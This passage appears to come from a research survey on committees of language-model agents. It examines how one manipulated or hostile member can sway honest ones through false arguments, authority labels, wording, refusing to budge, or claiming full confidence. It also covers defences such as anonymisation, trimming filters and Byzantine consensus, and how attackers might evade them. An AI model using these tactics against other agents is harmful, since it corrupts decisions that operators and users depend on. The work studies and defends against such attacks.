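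Hiding a model's earlier answer raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5 4B but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama. Laustsen and colleagues saw a similar split between larger models. Hiding the model's own first answer raised Qwen 72B's score when listening to Llama 70B from 0.13 to 0.76, but Llama's score when listening to Qwen stayed at 0.53. Whether a committee should show members their own first answers therefore depends on the model.

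### Sycophancy between models

Sycophancy usually means that a model agrees with its user too readily. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extend the term to models that put harmony with each other ahead of their task. They measure how often a group that starts divided, with at least one member right, fails to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. On common-sense questions, groups of two copies of Llama 3.3 70B failed in 86.4% of such cases, and groups of three failed in 49.4%. The measure overstates the harm to a voting committee because it counts a group of three as failing even if two members are right at the end.

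The researchers also used prompts to make members more or less agreeable. Among groups without a judge, those made up entirely of "peacemakers" did worst, and those that mixed peacemakers with "troublemakers" did best. The researchers had told the troublemakers to think for themselves, not to defend a wrong answer, so the result doesn't support tolerating a manipulated member.

Models may agree with each other for different reasons than they agree with users. Soffer and colleagues argue that training to please people should make models follow human majorities most readily. But in their tests, models adopted a wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from seven AI peers, and 11.8% of the time when it came from seven people. A model that has learned not to flatter users could therefore still yield to other models.

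### From one member's switches to the committee's decision

Even a low rate of harmful revision can overturn a majority if discussion continues long enough. Suppose the four honest members of a five-member committee start with the right answer. In each round, each of them switches to the manipulated member's answer with probability *s*, independently of the others and for good. After *t* rounds, an honest member is still right with probability *q* = (1 − *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The committee's decision is wrong once at least two have switched, and the probability of that is

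$$1 - q^4 - 4(1-q)\,q^3$$

| Chance of switching per round (*s*) | Wrong after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 10.0% | 22.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 29.8% | 54.1% |
| 0.2 | 18.1% | 66.9% | 89.4% |

A private vote would have been right every time, by four to one. With *s* at 0.1, a single-round test would suggest that the committee was fairly safe, but after five rounds the committee would be wrong more often than right.

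The value 0.1 is realistic for general knowledge. In the tests by Hussain and Nielbo, a single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right answers on MMLU, 36.5% on the hard science questions and 42.5% on obscure facts. At those rates, the committee would have a wrong majority after one round 6%, 46% and 57% of the time, respectively. A real committee would probably do better in the first round, because each honest member would also see three other members that agreed with it.

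Members may not switch independently. If all four always switched together, with the same probability of 0.1 per round, the decision would be wrong 10% of the time after one round and 41% after five. The chance of switching may also fall as the manipulated member runs out of new arguments, or rise as more members repeat its answer.

### When members persuade one another back

Honest members that still have the right answer can also win back those that have switched. Suppose each switched member returns with probability *r* per round. The average share of honest members on the wrong side then settles at *s*/(*s* + *r*). With *s* at 0.1, the chance of a wrong decision after five rounds is 54% if no one returns. If *r* is 0.3, the chance is 23% after five rounds and levels off at about 26%. If *r* is only 0.1, it is 41% after five rounds and eventually reaches 69%.

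In practice, *r* depends on how many members are still right. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers and controlled how many of them had the right answer. Its accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Suppose these rates apply to every honest member, whatever it answered before. While all four are right, each sees three right peers and one wrong one, and the chance that at least two will be wrong in the next round, enough for a wrong majority, is 6%. If one has switched, the other three each see two right peers and two wrong ones. The switched member will probably return to the right answer, but the others are now much more likely to switch, and the chance of a wrong majority in the next round rises to 38%. Mutual correction therefore works well against one isolated switch but can fail quickly after that.

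Long discussions tend to settle on the initial majority's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, three copies of a model, none of them manipulated, debated for up to twelve rounds. Of the groups that started divided, 94% to 99% ended unanimous, compared with about 36% when members reconsidered alone. In three-round debates, groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous adopted the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

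The agreement was weak evidence because, after twelve rounds, the three members' votes were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. An honest majority may therefore win back members it has lost, but a wrong majority is just as likely to win over the members who are still right. A manipulated member has a further advantage because nobody can persuade it to change its position.

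### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

None of these studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026. Most used openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, and those that examined internal activity used models with at most 27 billion. Laustsen and colleagues also used compressed models and allowed only one exchange. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how readily current leading models would give way in a committee.

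Stronger models may resist better because they know more, and knowledge predicted resistance better than size did. They also usually reason before answering, whereas models in many of these experiments had to answer immediately. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, reasoning halved the rate at which models followed wrong peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. But Qu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful revision only when all the peers were wrong.

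Greater capability also helps the attacker, because a stronger manipulated member can write more convincing false arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus are newer than GPT-4o, but both still gave way more often to a specific false argument than to a bare answer. Stronger members will also face harder questions, and an attacker can still choose claims that they cannot easily check. The tested models gave way most often on such claims.

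## Assigning roles and wording messages

Text that contains no argument can also change how a member votes. Researchers use the word "framing" for several kinds of such text, and different people control them:

- A **role** is what a member's own prompt tells it to be, such as a senior auditor. The operator writes it.
- A **label** is the name or title that other members see on its messages. The program that passes messages between members adds it.
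- **Wording** is how someone phrases a question or a message without changing its content. The operator usually words the question, but each member words its own messages.

In the tram committee, someone who controls E can choose E's wording and may be able to change its role. E has a label such as "transport expert" only if the operator assigned that label to its seat or the program lets members name themselves.

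### Titles make their holders harder to move

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) changed a member's role and label together. Two members discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One member was called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles based on a classification of power from social psychology. Legitimate power comes from a formal position (judge, foreman, management), referent power from respect or personal appeal (supervisor, leader, mentor), and expert power from knowledge or skill (specialist, expert, attorney).

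The General Public member went first, and the two alternated for 12 turns. The researchers compared its preference after turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 with the titled member's preference after its first message. They chose a task with no definite right answer so that the members would not agree simply because both had found it.

With DeepSeek R1 on one set of texts, agreement with the "Expert" rose from 82.5% at turn 1 to 92.5% at turn 4 and 95.0% at turn 12. With GPT-4o on the same texts, agreement had risen by turn 4 by 7 to 8 percentage points for expert and referent titles, but only 2 to 3 points for legitimate titles. The researchers conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones. However, the rise with DeepSeek R1 was 10 to 12 points for all three types, so this ranking may not apply to other models.

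A titled member might also write better arguments, so a second experiment took existing discussions between two General Public members and changed only the second member's name. With GPT-4o, two untitled members agreed in 91.3% of cases at the start. Agreement fell to 65.0% when the second member was called "Expert" and to 53.8% when it was called "Judge". The title made its holder less likely to agree with the first speaker.

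On this evidence, titled members gain influence mainly by holding their position while untitled ones remain willing to change theirs. The title did not make GPT-4o's General Public member especially likely to agree. After 12 turns, it agreed with the "Expert" in 70.0% of cases, compared with 97.5% for an untitled partner. A title also had no influence without a clear position. When GPT-4o's titled member rated the two texts equally, agreement with it fell by 31 to 36 points on average.

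An honest member with a title and a wrong answer can therefore act much like the manipulated member in the averaging model, which wins by never changing its position. An operator who labels one member "Expert" may create this problem by accident. The study covers only two models talking in pairs, so it doesn't show what happens when every member has an expert role, as in many committee designs.

### The same objection from an expert

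In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) kept the objection the same and changed only the objector's label. A model read an excerpt and answered a yes-or-no question about medicine, science or law, with 1,989 questions in total. It then reconsidered the same answer under three separate conditions: with no objection, after another assistant disagreed, and after an assistant described as specialised in the field disagreed. The objector gave the opposite answer and no reasons.

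The table shows what the expert label added to an anonymous objection, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in answers reversed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

The accuracy changes for Mistral and Claude are small enough to be due to chance. The label made four of the five models reverse their answers more often but clearly lowered accuracy for only two, so counting reversals is a poor measure of the harm such a label does.

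All five models still lost accuracy when an expert disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 points compared with their first answers. Tang and Lin explain this with a simple condition. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate of harmful revision and *b* the rate of beneficial revision. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so revision helps only if

$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If 90% of a model's first answers are right, for example, revision raises its accuracy only if *b* is more than nine times *h*. In a test where the expert also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy. It corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones, which lowered it by 25.4 points.

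Even a modest label effect can make a committee much more likely to reach a wrong majority. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers after an anonymous objection and 16.9% after an objection labeled as an expert's. In the earlier example of four honest members facing a manipulated fifth, a 10% chance of each honest member switching per round produced a wrong majority 5.2% of the time after one round and 29.8% after three. With a 16.9% chance, these figures rise to 13.5% and 56.9%.

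In the cleanest test, the anonymous source and the expert gave the same two-sentence argument. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the increase averaged 2.0 points. Newer models may be less sensitive to titles when they have an argument to assess, but this does not hold for all of them when the objection comes without an argument. GPT-5.6-terra reversed 6.8 points more often when a bare objection came from an expert, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers.

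Adding that the expert might be wrong also cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%, and GPT-5.6-terra's from 13.6% to 9.2%. When the objection was a bare answer, harmful revisions across three models fell from 171 to 76 if the models were told to revise only when the excerpt supported the change. This instruction helped much less when the objector gave an argument, and it made no significant difference for the four newer models.

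### Model names as labels

Labels can do harm even when they imply no rank. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. The agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes in one game and agree on which members to remove in another, and no agent gained by supporting its own family.

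When agents could see one another's model family, they tended to adopt the votes of agents with the same label, and the groups split into factions. Across the cooperative tasks, the success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and groups took 30% more rounds on average. Agents still split by label when the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models, or replaced them with colours. The factions disappeared when the researchers hid the labels.

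Labels also made groups less accurate. In a version of the election where the leader's answer to a hard science question became the group's answer, labelled groups answered correctly about 10% less often, in relative terms, than unlabelled ones. No agent was manipulated in these tests, but the results with shuffled labels suggest that a manipulated member could gain allies just by sharing a label with several honest ones.

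### Two wordings of one question

Private voting keeps labels out of the decision, but not the wording of the question, which reaches every member.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a problem about a vote by all living people. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. One version of the problem states that choosing A guarantees survival. The other leaves the reader to infer this, and states that everyone survives if most people choose B. The two versions have the same consequences except in an exact tie, for which the second doesn't specify an outcome.

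Each model answered each version 20 times, with no contact between models. They chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The increase varied by family. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100% and DeepSeek's only from 25% to 35%, but the share choosing B rose in all 11.

As with other shared errors, a vote cannot cancel an influence that shifts all the members in the same direction, and it can make the effect larger. If five members each chose B independently at the average rates, B would win a majority less than 0.1% of the time with the first wording and 82% with the second. Mixing model families would help only a little, since nearly all of them shifted substantially.

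The result comes from a single problem with no right answer, and the models had to reply with one letter. Answers about a factual claim with documents attached would probably be less sensitive to wording. Still, whoever words the question may have more influence than any voter, so an operator should not let a committee member rewrite it for the others. A simple check is to ask the question in two equivalent ways and have a person review the case if the results differ.

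### Small differences repeated over thirty rounds

Members also word their own messages. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested how eight small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) respond to the same estimate when it is worded differently. Each model gave its confidence in a claim, for example 35%, then read another participant's estimate, for example 80%. The message was neutral, assertive ("I'm certain"), hedged (the speaker was only guessing), or neutral but long. Dhayalkar included the long version to separate the effect of confident wording from that of length.

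Dhayalkar used 73,080 such measurements to build a table of how each model updates its belief, then simulated 10,000 agents that followed the table. Each agent read one neighbour's estimate per round for 30 rounds. The network, the starting beliefs and the choice of neighbours stayed the same, and only the wording changed.

For Qwen2.5 3B, average belief ended at 0.45 with neutral messages, 0.30 with assertive ones and 0.61 with hedged ones. Across the eight models, the gap between the highest and lowest results in matched runs averaged between 0.12 and 0.43. Some of these effects were too small to detect in a single exchange, but they grew because each round started from beliefs that the previous one had shifted. If wording moves the average by 0.01 per round, the total shift after thirty rounds is 0.30.

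In the simulation, assertive messages led to lower average belief than neutral ones for seven of the eight models. Lower belief is not necessarily worse, because two of the four simulated claims were false. Every agent used the same style, so the simulation shows how a group's shared style can change its conclusion, but not how one assertive member would affect neutral ones. Dhayalkar checked the update tables against real groups of 12 models, but only with neutral messages. For a committee that stops after two or three rounds, wording is probably a smaller risk than a specific false argument.

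### Removing identities from messages

The main remedy for labels is to hide them. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for titles that signal authority, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend it for model names. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, also hide from each member which answer is its own.

An ordinary discussion prompt gives a member its own latest answer under one heading and the other members' answers under another. The anonymised version lists all the answers together in random order, as opinions from agents. The members need no retraining, and the program can keep a private record of which member wrote each answer.

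To measure the effect, the researchers looked at cases where a member and one peer had given different answers. Conformity, in their narrower sense, is how often the member then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. They extended the counting model from their earlier work on voting and discussion. The member already has *α*<sub>self</sub> points for its own answer and *α*<sub>peer</sub> for the peer's. After reading both, it adds *w*<sub>self</sub> and *w*<sub>peer</sub> points to them, which brings its total to *S*. The gap between conformity and obstinacy is then

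$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{self}})}{S}$$

The first bracket reflects what the member already believed, and the second reflects whose answer it was. If the member cannot tell whose answer is whose, the two weights are equal and the second bracket is zero. The identity bias coefficient is therefore the gap in the ordinary discussion minus the gap in the anonymised one. A positive value means the member favours its peers, and a negative value means it favours itself.

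The table shows the results for medical exam questions.

| Model | Ordinary: adopts peer's / keeps own | Anonymised: adopts peer's / keeps own | Identity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% / 19.2% | 51.2% / 48.8% | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% / 27.4% | 49.8% / 47.1% | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% / 39.2% | 39.2% / 54.9% | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% / 38.2% | 50.9% / 47.3% | 0.200 |
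| Mistral 7B | 40.4% / 48.6% | 40.8% / 47.5% | −0.015 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it grew in the second round of discussion. For Qwen2.5 32B on these medical questions, anonymity reduced harmful revision by 64.3% and beneficial revision by only 14.9%. This made the ratio *b*/*h*, which determines whether revision helps, about 2.4 times as large. In most other cases, harmful revision also fell by more than beneficial revision.

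Overall accuracy hardly changed. Choi and colleagues expected this, since hiding who wrote an answer gives members no new information about which answer is right. The argument for anonymity is therefore that fewer right answers are lost, not that an honest committee gets better results. They did not test anonymity with a manipulated member.

Anonymity can also make a model that tends to keep its own answer more likely to switch. On school arithmetic, Mistral 7B adopted the peer's answer in 23.3% of disagreements when it could tell which answer was its own, and in 30.2% when it could not. An operator should therefore hide titles and model names by default, but test each model before hiding which answer is its own.

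### When one member really is an expert

A label can carry useful information, which is lost when the label is hidden. Choi and colleagues tested whether this loss matters by giving committee members different roles for the medical questions, including "Doctor" and a general "Assistant". Anonymity reduced the rate at which others adopted the doctor's answers from 52.2% to 34.8%, and the assistant's from 64.3% to 42.9%, a fall of one third in both cases. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant (both were right about 80% of the time), so the "Doctor" label did not indicate any real expertise that anonymity could hide.

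Anonymity could make a member less accurate. Suppose a member that is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question reads the answer of an expert that is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the member can identify the expert and always follows it, it will be right 95% of the time. If it cannot tell which answer is the expert's and picks one at random when the two differ, it will be right 82.5% of the time, a drop of 12.5 percentage points.

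Suppose someone has manipulated the expert to always answer wrongly. A member that follows the label is then never right, while one that picks at random is right 35% of the time. By the same reasoning as for discussion, showing the label is worthwhile only if the chance that the expert is manipulated is below 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 35), or about 26%. If the expert is only slightly better, being right 75% of the time, the label adds 2.5 points and the limit drops to about 7%.

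An operator can also use expertise without showing it to the other members, for example by giving a member with a measured record more weight in the final count. The others then judge that member's argument without knowing its rank. A manipulated expert would still have the extra weight, but its title would not help it win other votes. The program must still keep some identities. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes company workflows in which roles come with different permissions and decision rights, so the program has to record which agent may approve a payment.

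### What anonymity leaves visible

Removing the name from a message leaves any claims of confidence or expertise in its text. Zhu and colleagues point out that models in a text discussion have no tone of voice or facial expression, so they can show confidence only in words or numbers. A manipulated member can write that it is certain, or mention years of experience in transport finance, under any name or none. A program can easily delete a title from a heading, but finding every claim to authority in the text is much harder.

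Writing style can also reveal something about the author. Del Giudice and colleagues found that messages from a model's own family seemed slightly more familiar to it, even without labels. This had little effect on whose votes models adopted, so style is a minor concern for cooperation. In a long discussion, members might recognise an anonymous author because it keeps making the same point.

Anonymity also doesn't hide how many messages support an answer, and repeated answers can sway models even when no speaker is named. The operator could have another model rewrite every message in the same plain style, but that model could drop a decisive fact or be manipulated itself.

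## Reaching agreement over many rounds when one member is hostile

Some committees have no central program to count votes. Their members may run on different companies' servers and message each other directly, so each member has to work out for itself what the group has decided. A hostile member can then tell A that the tram claim is true and tell B that it is false. Engineers of distributed systems, such as databases copied across many machines, have studied this problem since around 1980, and several research groups have recently tried the engineers' methods on language models.

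### The Byzantine generals problem

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem as a story about several generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. They need to attack or retreat together, but some of them are traitors who may tell anyone anything. The loyal generals need a procedure that leads them all to the same plan, whatever the traitors do.

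Liang and Vaidya (2011), in *New Efficient Error-Free Multi-Valued Consensus with Byzantine Failures*, list three requirements for such a procedure. For a committee, they are:

- **Agreement:** all honest members end with the same answer.
- **Validity:** if all honest members start with the same answer, they end with that answer.
- **Termination:** every honest member eventually decides.

A committee can easily meet some of these conditions and fail another. A committee that always answers "false" has agreement and termination but not validity. Members that keep their first answers have validity and termination, but they may never agree. The unanimity rule for the tram claim fails termination because E can keep disagreeing forever.

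### Why three members cannot tolerate one liar

Suppose A reads the cost table and has to pass its answer to B and C. If A is honest, the honest members among B and C must accept its answer. If A is lying, B and C must still end up with the same answer as each other. Messages are unsigned, so B knows who sent each message it receives but cannot prove to C what the message said. Consider three cases:

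1. A is honest and sends "true" to both. C is hostile and tells B that A said "false". B must accept "true".
2. A is honest and sends "false" to both. B is hostile and tells C that A said "true". C must accept "false".
3. A is hostile and sends "true" to B and "false" to C. B and C honestly tell each other what they received.

In case 3, B has the same messages as in case 1, so it accepts "true". C has the same messages as in case 2, so it accepts "false". The two honest members therefore disagree. Further rounds don't help, because the liar can keep up the same pretence in each one.

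Adding a fourth member solves the problem. A sends its answer to B, C and D, who then tell each other what they received. Each now has three reports and takes the majority. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each still have two correct reports out of three. If A lies, the other three are honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same majority. When every member has an answer to share, they repeat the procedure with each member in A's role, and the honest members finish with identical lists of answers.

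In general, a committee needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. If 3*f* were enough, three members could each play the parts of *f* members and so solve the three-member problem, which is impossible. One liar therefore requires four members and two require seven, so the tram committee of five can tolerate one liar but not two. Anand and Pappas (2026) note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that exact agreement also takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages.

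### What signatures and shared messages change

A digital signature is a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. If A signs its messages, C can no longer invent a message from A, which rules out the first two cases. In the third case, B and C show each other what they received, see that A signed two contradictory answers, and both use a default chosen in advance. With signatures, three members can agree on what A said even if one of them lies. If each member has its own answer, validity still requires an honest majority, or 2*f* + 1 members.

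A common broadcast, which sends everyone the same message, also prevents a member from telling different members different things. Most committees of language models already have one, because a single program collects the messages and puts the same text into every member's prompt. All honest members then have the same list of messages, and any fixed rule applied to that list gives them the same answer at once. The 3*f* + 1 bound therefore does not matter if the program is trustworthy. It matters most for committees whose members have different owners and no server they all trust.

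### Agreement is not truth

The members can meet all three requirements and still agree on a wrong answer. If all the honest members misread the cost table in the same way, validity requires them to agree on that misreading.

Validity also guarantees very little when honest members start with different answers. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) points out that they may agree on a value that no honest member proposed. Its method decides a number one binary digit at a time. Suppose three honest members propose 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. The majority for each digit gives 111, or 7, which none of them proposed.

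An operator might want a guarantee that an honest member proposed the agreed answer. With only two possible answers, ordinary validity provides this. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) notes that the guarantee is impossible when there are many possible answers. Suppose five members each propose a different number, and one of them is hostile but follows the rules. Whichever number the group picks, the hostile member might have proposed it. Signatures don't help, because a signature proves only who proposed a number. One weaker guarantee allows the group to agree on either an honest member's value or "no decision". Another, for numerical answers, keeps the result between the lowest and highest values proposed by honest members.

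Agreement and accuracy can also diverge when no member is hostile. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026), groups of GPT-5.6 or Claude models planned staffing for three roles over ten rounds, and the median number for each role was the group's answer. In the harder of two tasks, six members each held different facts. Two facts described the same contract in different units, and a third cancelled a contract that a fourth had added. A group counted as accurate if its answer was within one worker of the right number for every role, and as agreeing if its members' numbers were within one worker of each other.

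| What members shared | Accurate and agreed | Accurate but divided | Agreed but wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers with explanations | 92 | 72 | 8 | 68 |
| Numbers only | 1 | 1 | 37 | 201 |

Each row covers 240 runs. When members shared only numbers, 37 of the 38 groups that agreed were wrong. When members also explained their numbers, agreement was a sign of accuracy, but an operator who accepted only unanimous answers would have discarded 72 accurate ones. Of the groups that shared explanations, 193 were accurate at some point, and 37 of those later became inaccurate at least once.

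### How well language models agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement through conversation alone. Each honest member starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sends the others a number and a short justification, reads a summary of the others' messages, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all members vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds only if all honest members then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No member benefits from any particular number.

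The researchers first ran 600 games without any hostile member, using two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model in groups of 4, 8 and 16.

| Runs | Reached valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, no mention of hostile members | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, told that hostile members might exist | 59.1% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

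Just mentioning that some members might be hostile made the larger model less successful, and it converged in half the time without the warning. In the debate experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, a similar warning helped most models. A warning may make members more careful about false arguments but also less willing to settle on a common answer.

The researchers then added one to four hostile members to eight honest copies of Qwen3 14B and ran each version 25 times. Even one hostile member sharply reduced the success rate. Groups mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on an illegitimate number, so the hostile members did more to prevent agreement than to influence what the groups agreed on.

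The rules of the game probably contributed to this. With three or four hostile members, ending the game took eight votes, so every honest member had to vote to stop if no hostile member did. With one hostile member, six votes out of nine were enough, so the voting rule alone cannot explain the failures in that case. The honest members' instructions were also inconsistent. One line required all agents to propose the same number, which a hostile member could prevent indefinitely, while another required this only of the honest agents.

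Hostile members in this game could not send different messages to different peers, fake their identity or block messages. Everyone therefore saw the same proposals, so a short program could have produced agreement at once. If every member had announced its starting number and the program had picked the smallest, all 600 games without a hostile member would have succeeded after one round.

With a hostile member present, the smallest number would be a poor choice because that member could propose 0. The median is safer, although the hostile member can still supply it. In a group of nine, a hostile member that proposed 25 without seeing the other numbers would supply the median about a quarter of the time, but the result would still lie within the range of the honest numbers. The low success rates therefore show how badly these models coordinated by talking, and they are a good reason to leave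 the final step of agreement to code.

### Removing extreme numbers

Anand and Pappas tested a partial version of this remedy. Fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model tried to agree on a number between 0 and 50 while hostile members pushed some of them up and others down. Groups often failed with only two hostile members, although in theory 15 honest members can tolerate seven, because the total of 22 members is 3 × 7 + 1.

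The researchers then added a filter, which runs in code before the members read each other's numbers. If the operator expects up to *B* hostile members, the filter sorts the numbers and removes the *B* smallest and the *B* largest. With *B* = 1 and the numbers 18, 22, 25, 27 and 50, members see only 22, 25 and 27. A hostile member's number can pass the filter only if it lies within the range of the honest members' numbers, so the filter provides the weaker guarantee described above for numbers.

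The table shows how often groups agreed at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No hostile members, no filter | Two hostile: no filter / filter | Four hostile: no filter / filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% / 100% | 30% / 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the filter clearly helped. Extra rounds did not help groups with six hostile members and no filter, none of which agreed within 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of hostile members, since every group agreed when the program removed six numbers from each end but only four, two or no members were hostile.

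The filter kept working even with more than seven hostile members, but this result reflects the attackers' behavior more than the theory. The attackers had not been told about the filter, and they proposed numbers near the ends of the range, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a hostile member could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest members' range. Their test was also easier than the one by Berdoz and colleagues, because it counted agreement on any number as success.

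Trimming does nothing for a yes-or-no question. Removing one vote from each end takes away one "true" and one "false", which leaves the majority as it was. (If the vote is unanimous, it takes away two identical votes, which doesn't change the result either.)

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt trimming to answers that have no numerical order. In their design, Self-Anchored Consensus, each member ranks the others' answers by how likely it thinks they are to be correct:

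1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the members it is linked to.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer by checking it against its own solution, and ignores any confidence that the neighbour claims.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest. *F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the operator expects any member to have.
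5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

Members repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds (six in the tests). With six rounds, a committee of seven makes 91 calls to a language model, compared with 7 for a private vote.

Members don't all need to be linked to each other, but if each one discards up to *F* messages, a committee with few links could split into groups that no longer hear from each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. A chain fails this test even for *F* = 1, because the members at its two ends have only one neighbour each. A fully linked committee passes for *F* = 2 with five members and for *F* = 3 with seven.

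If the network passes, at least one member can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after every member has discarded *F* messages. The filter also ensures that a reliable member never keeps an answer that it scored lower than every reliable member's answer. It doesn't ensure that the answers kept are true, because a false answer that a member finds convincing gets a high score and stays. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident member may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

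Most of the tests used four stronger honest members, two weaker ones and one hostile one. With GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model, a majority of the honest members ended with the right answer on 78% to 79% of 100 competition mathematics problems. The stronger members' own accuracy hardly changed over the six rounds, so the design largely prevented the hostile member from doing damage.

In a test with a much more capable model, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked with three hostile members on problems from a mathematics tournament. All four got every problem right before any discussion, so a private vote would have been right every time, by four to three. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, they were right 93.3% of the time. The protocol prevented most of the damage that discussion could have done, but the committee would have done better without discussion.

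The hostile members were also easy to catch, because they sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. The tests therefore don't show how well members can score a wrong answer written to persuade them.

### Confidence-weighted voting and the 85.7% claim

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that their design works when 85.7% of members are faulty, which means six out of seven. The classical bound for unsigned messages allows only two out of seven. Their procedure has three steps:

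1. Each member gives an answer, together with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each member adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than it is.
3. The committee chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Suppose A, B, C and D answer "true" with a confidence of 0.9, while E answers "false" with 1.0. All four honest members switch to "false" in the second step. The outcome therefore depends on where the confidence figures come from.

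In one version the researchers tested, members state their own confidence. In the other, the operator estimates their confidence with a small classifier, trained to predict from each model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Each test used only ten questions, which the researchers picked because a stronger model did well on them and a weaker one did badly.

The "Byzantine" members were weaker models that worked under ordinary instructions and did not try to deceive anyone. When members stated their own confidence, the weaker model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger was GPT-4o-mini. When the classifier supplied the confidence, they were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for fully linked committees with six weaker members and one stronger one.

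| Source of confidence | Task | Members right at first | Members right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by members | School arithmetic | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Stated by members | Safety of requests | 25.7% | 30.0% |
| Classifier | School arithmetic | 14.3% | 100% |
| Classifier | Safety of requests | 14.3% | 100% |

In the first row, the six "faulty" members must have been right about 65% of the time even if the stronger member never made a mistake. In the second row, stating confidence barely helped, although no member was lying about its confidence.

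The classifier results are more impressive, because only the stronger member started with the right answer and the classifier identified it on every question. But ten selected questions are too few to establish how reliable this is. On a larger set of arithmetic answers, the best classifiers were right about 85% of the time. The method also requires access to the internal activity of all seven models, which a hostile owner could withhold or falsify.

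The 85.7% figure is therefore consistent with the classical bound. The bound covers members that lie, coordinate and tell different peers different things, while the experiment covers honest mistakes by weaker models. A rule based only on members' reports can't reliably let one honest member overrule six liars, because it would also let one liar overrule six honest members.

Lee and colleagues tested the version in which members state their confidence against hostile members that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. With one hostile member in a fully linked committee of seven, the stronger members' accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%. With three hostile members, the accuracy of the four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 100% to 10%.

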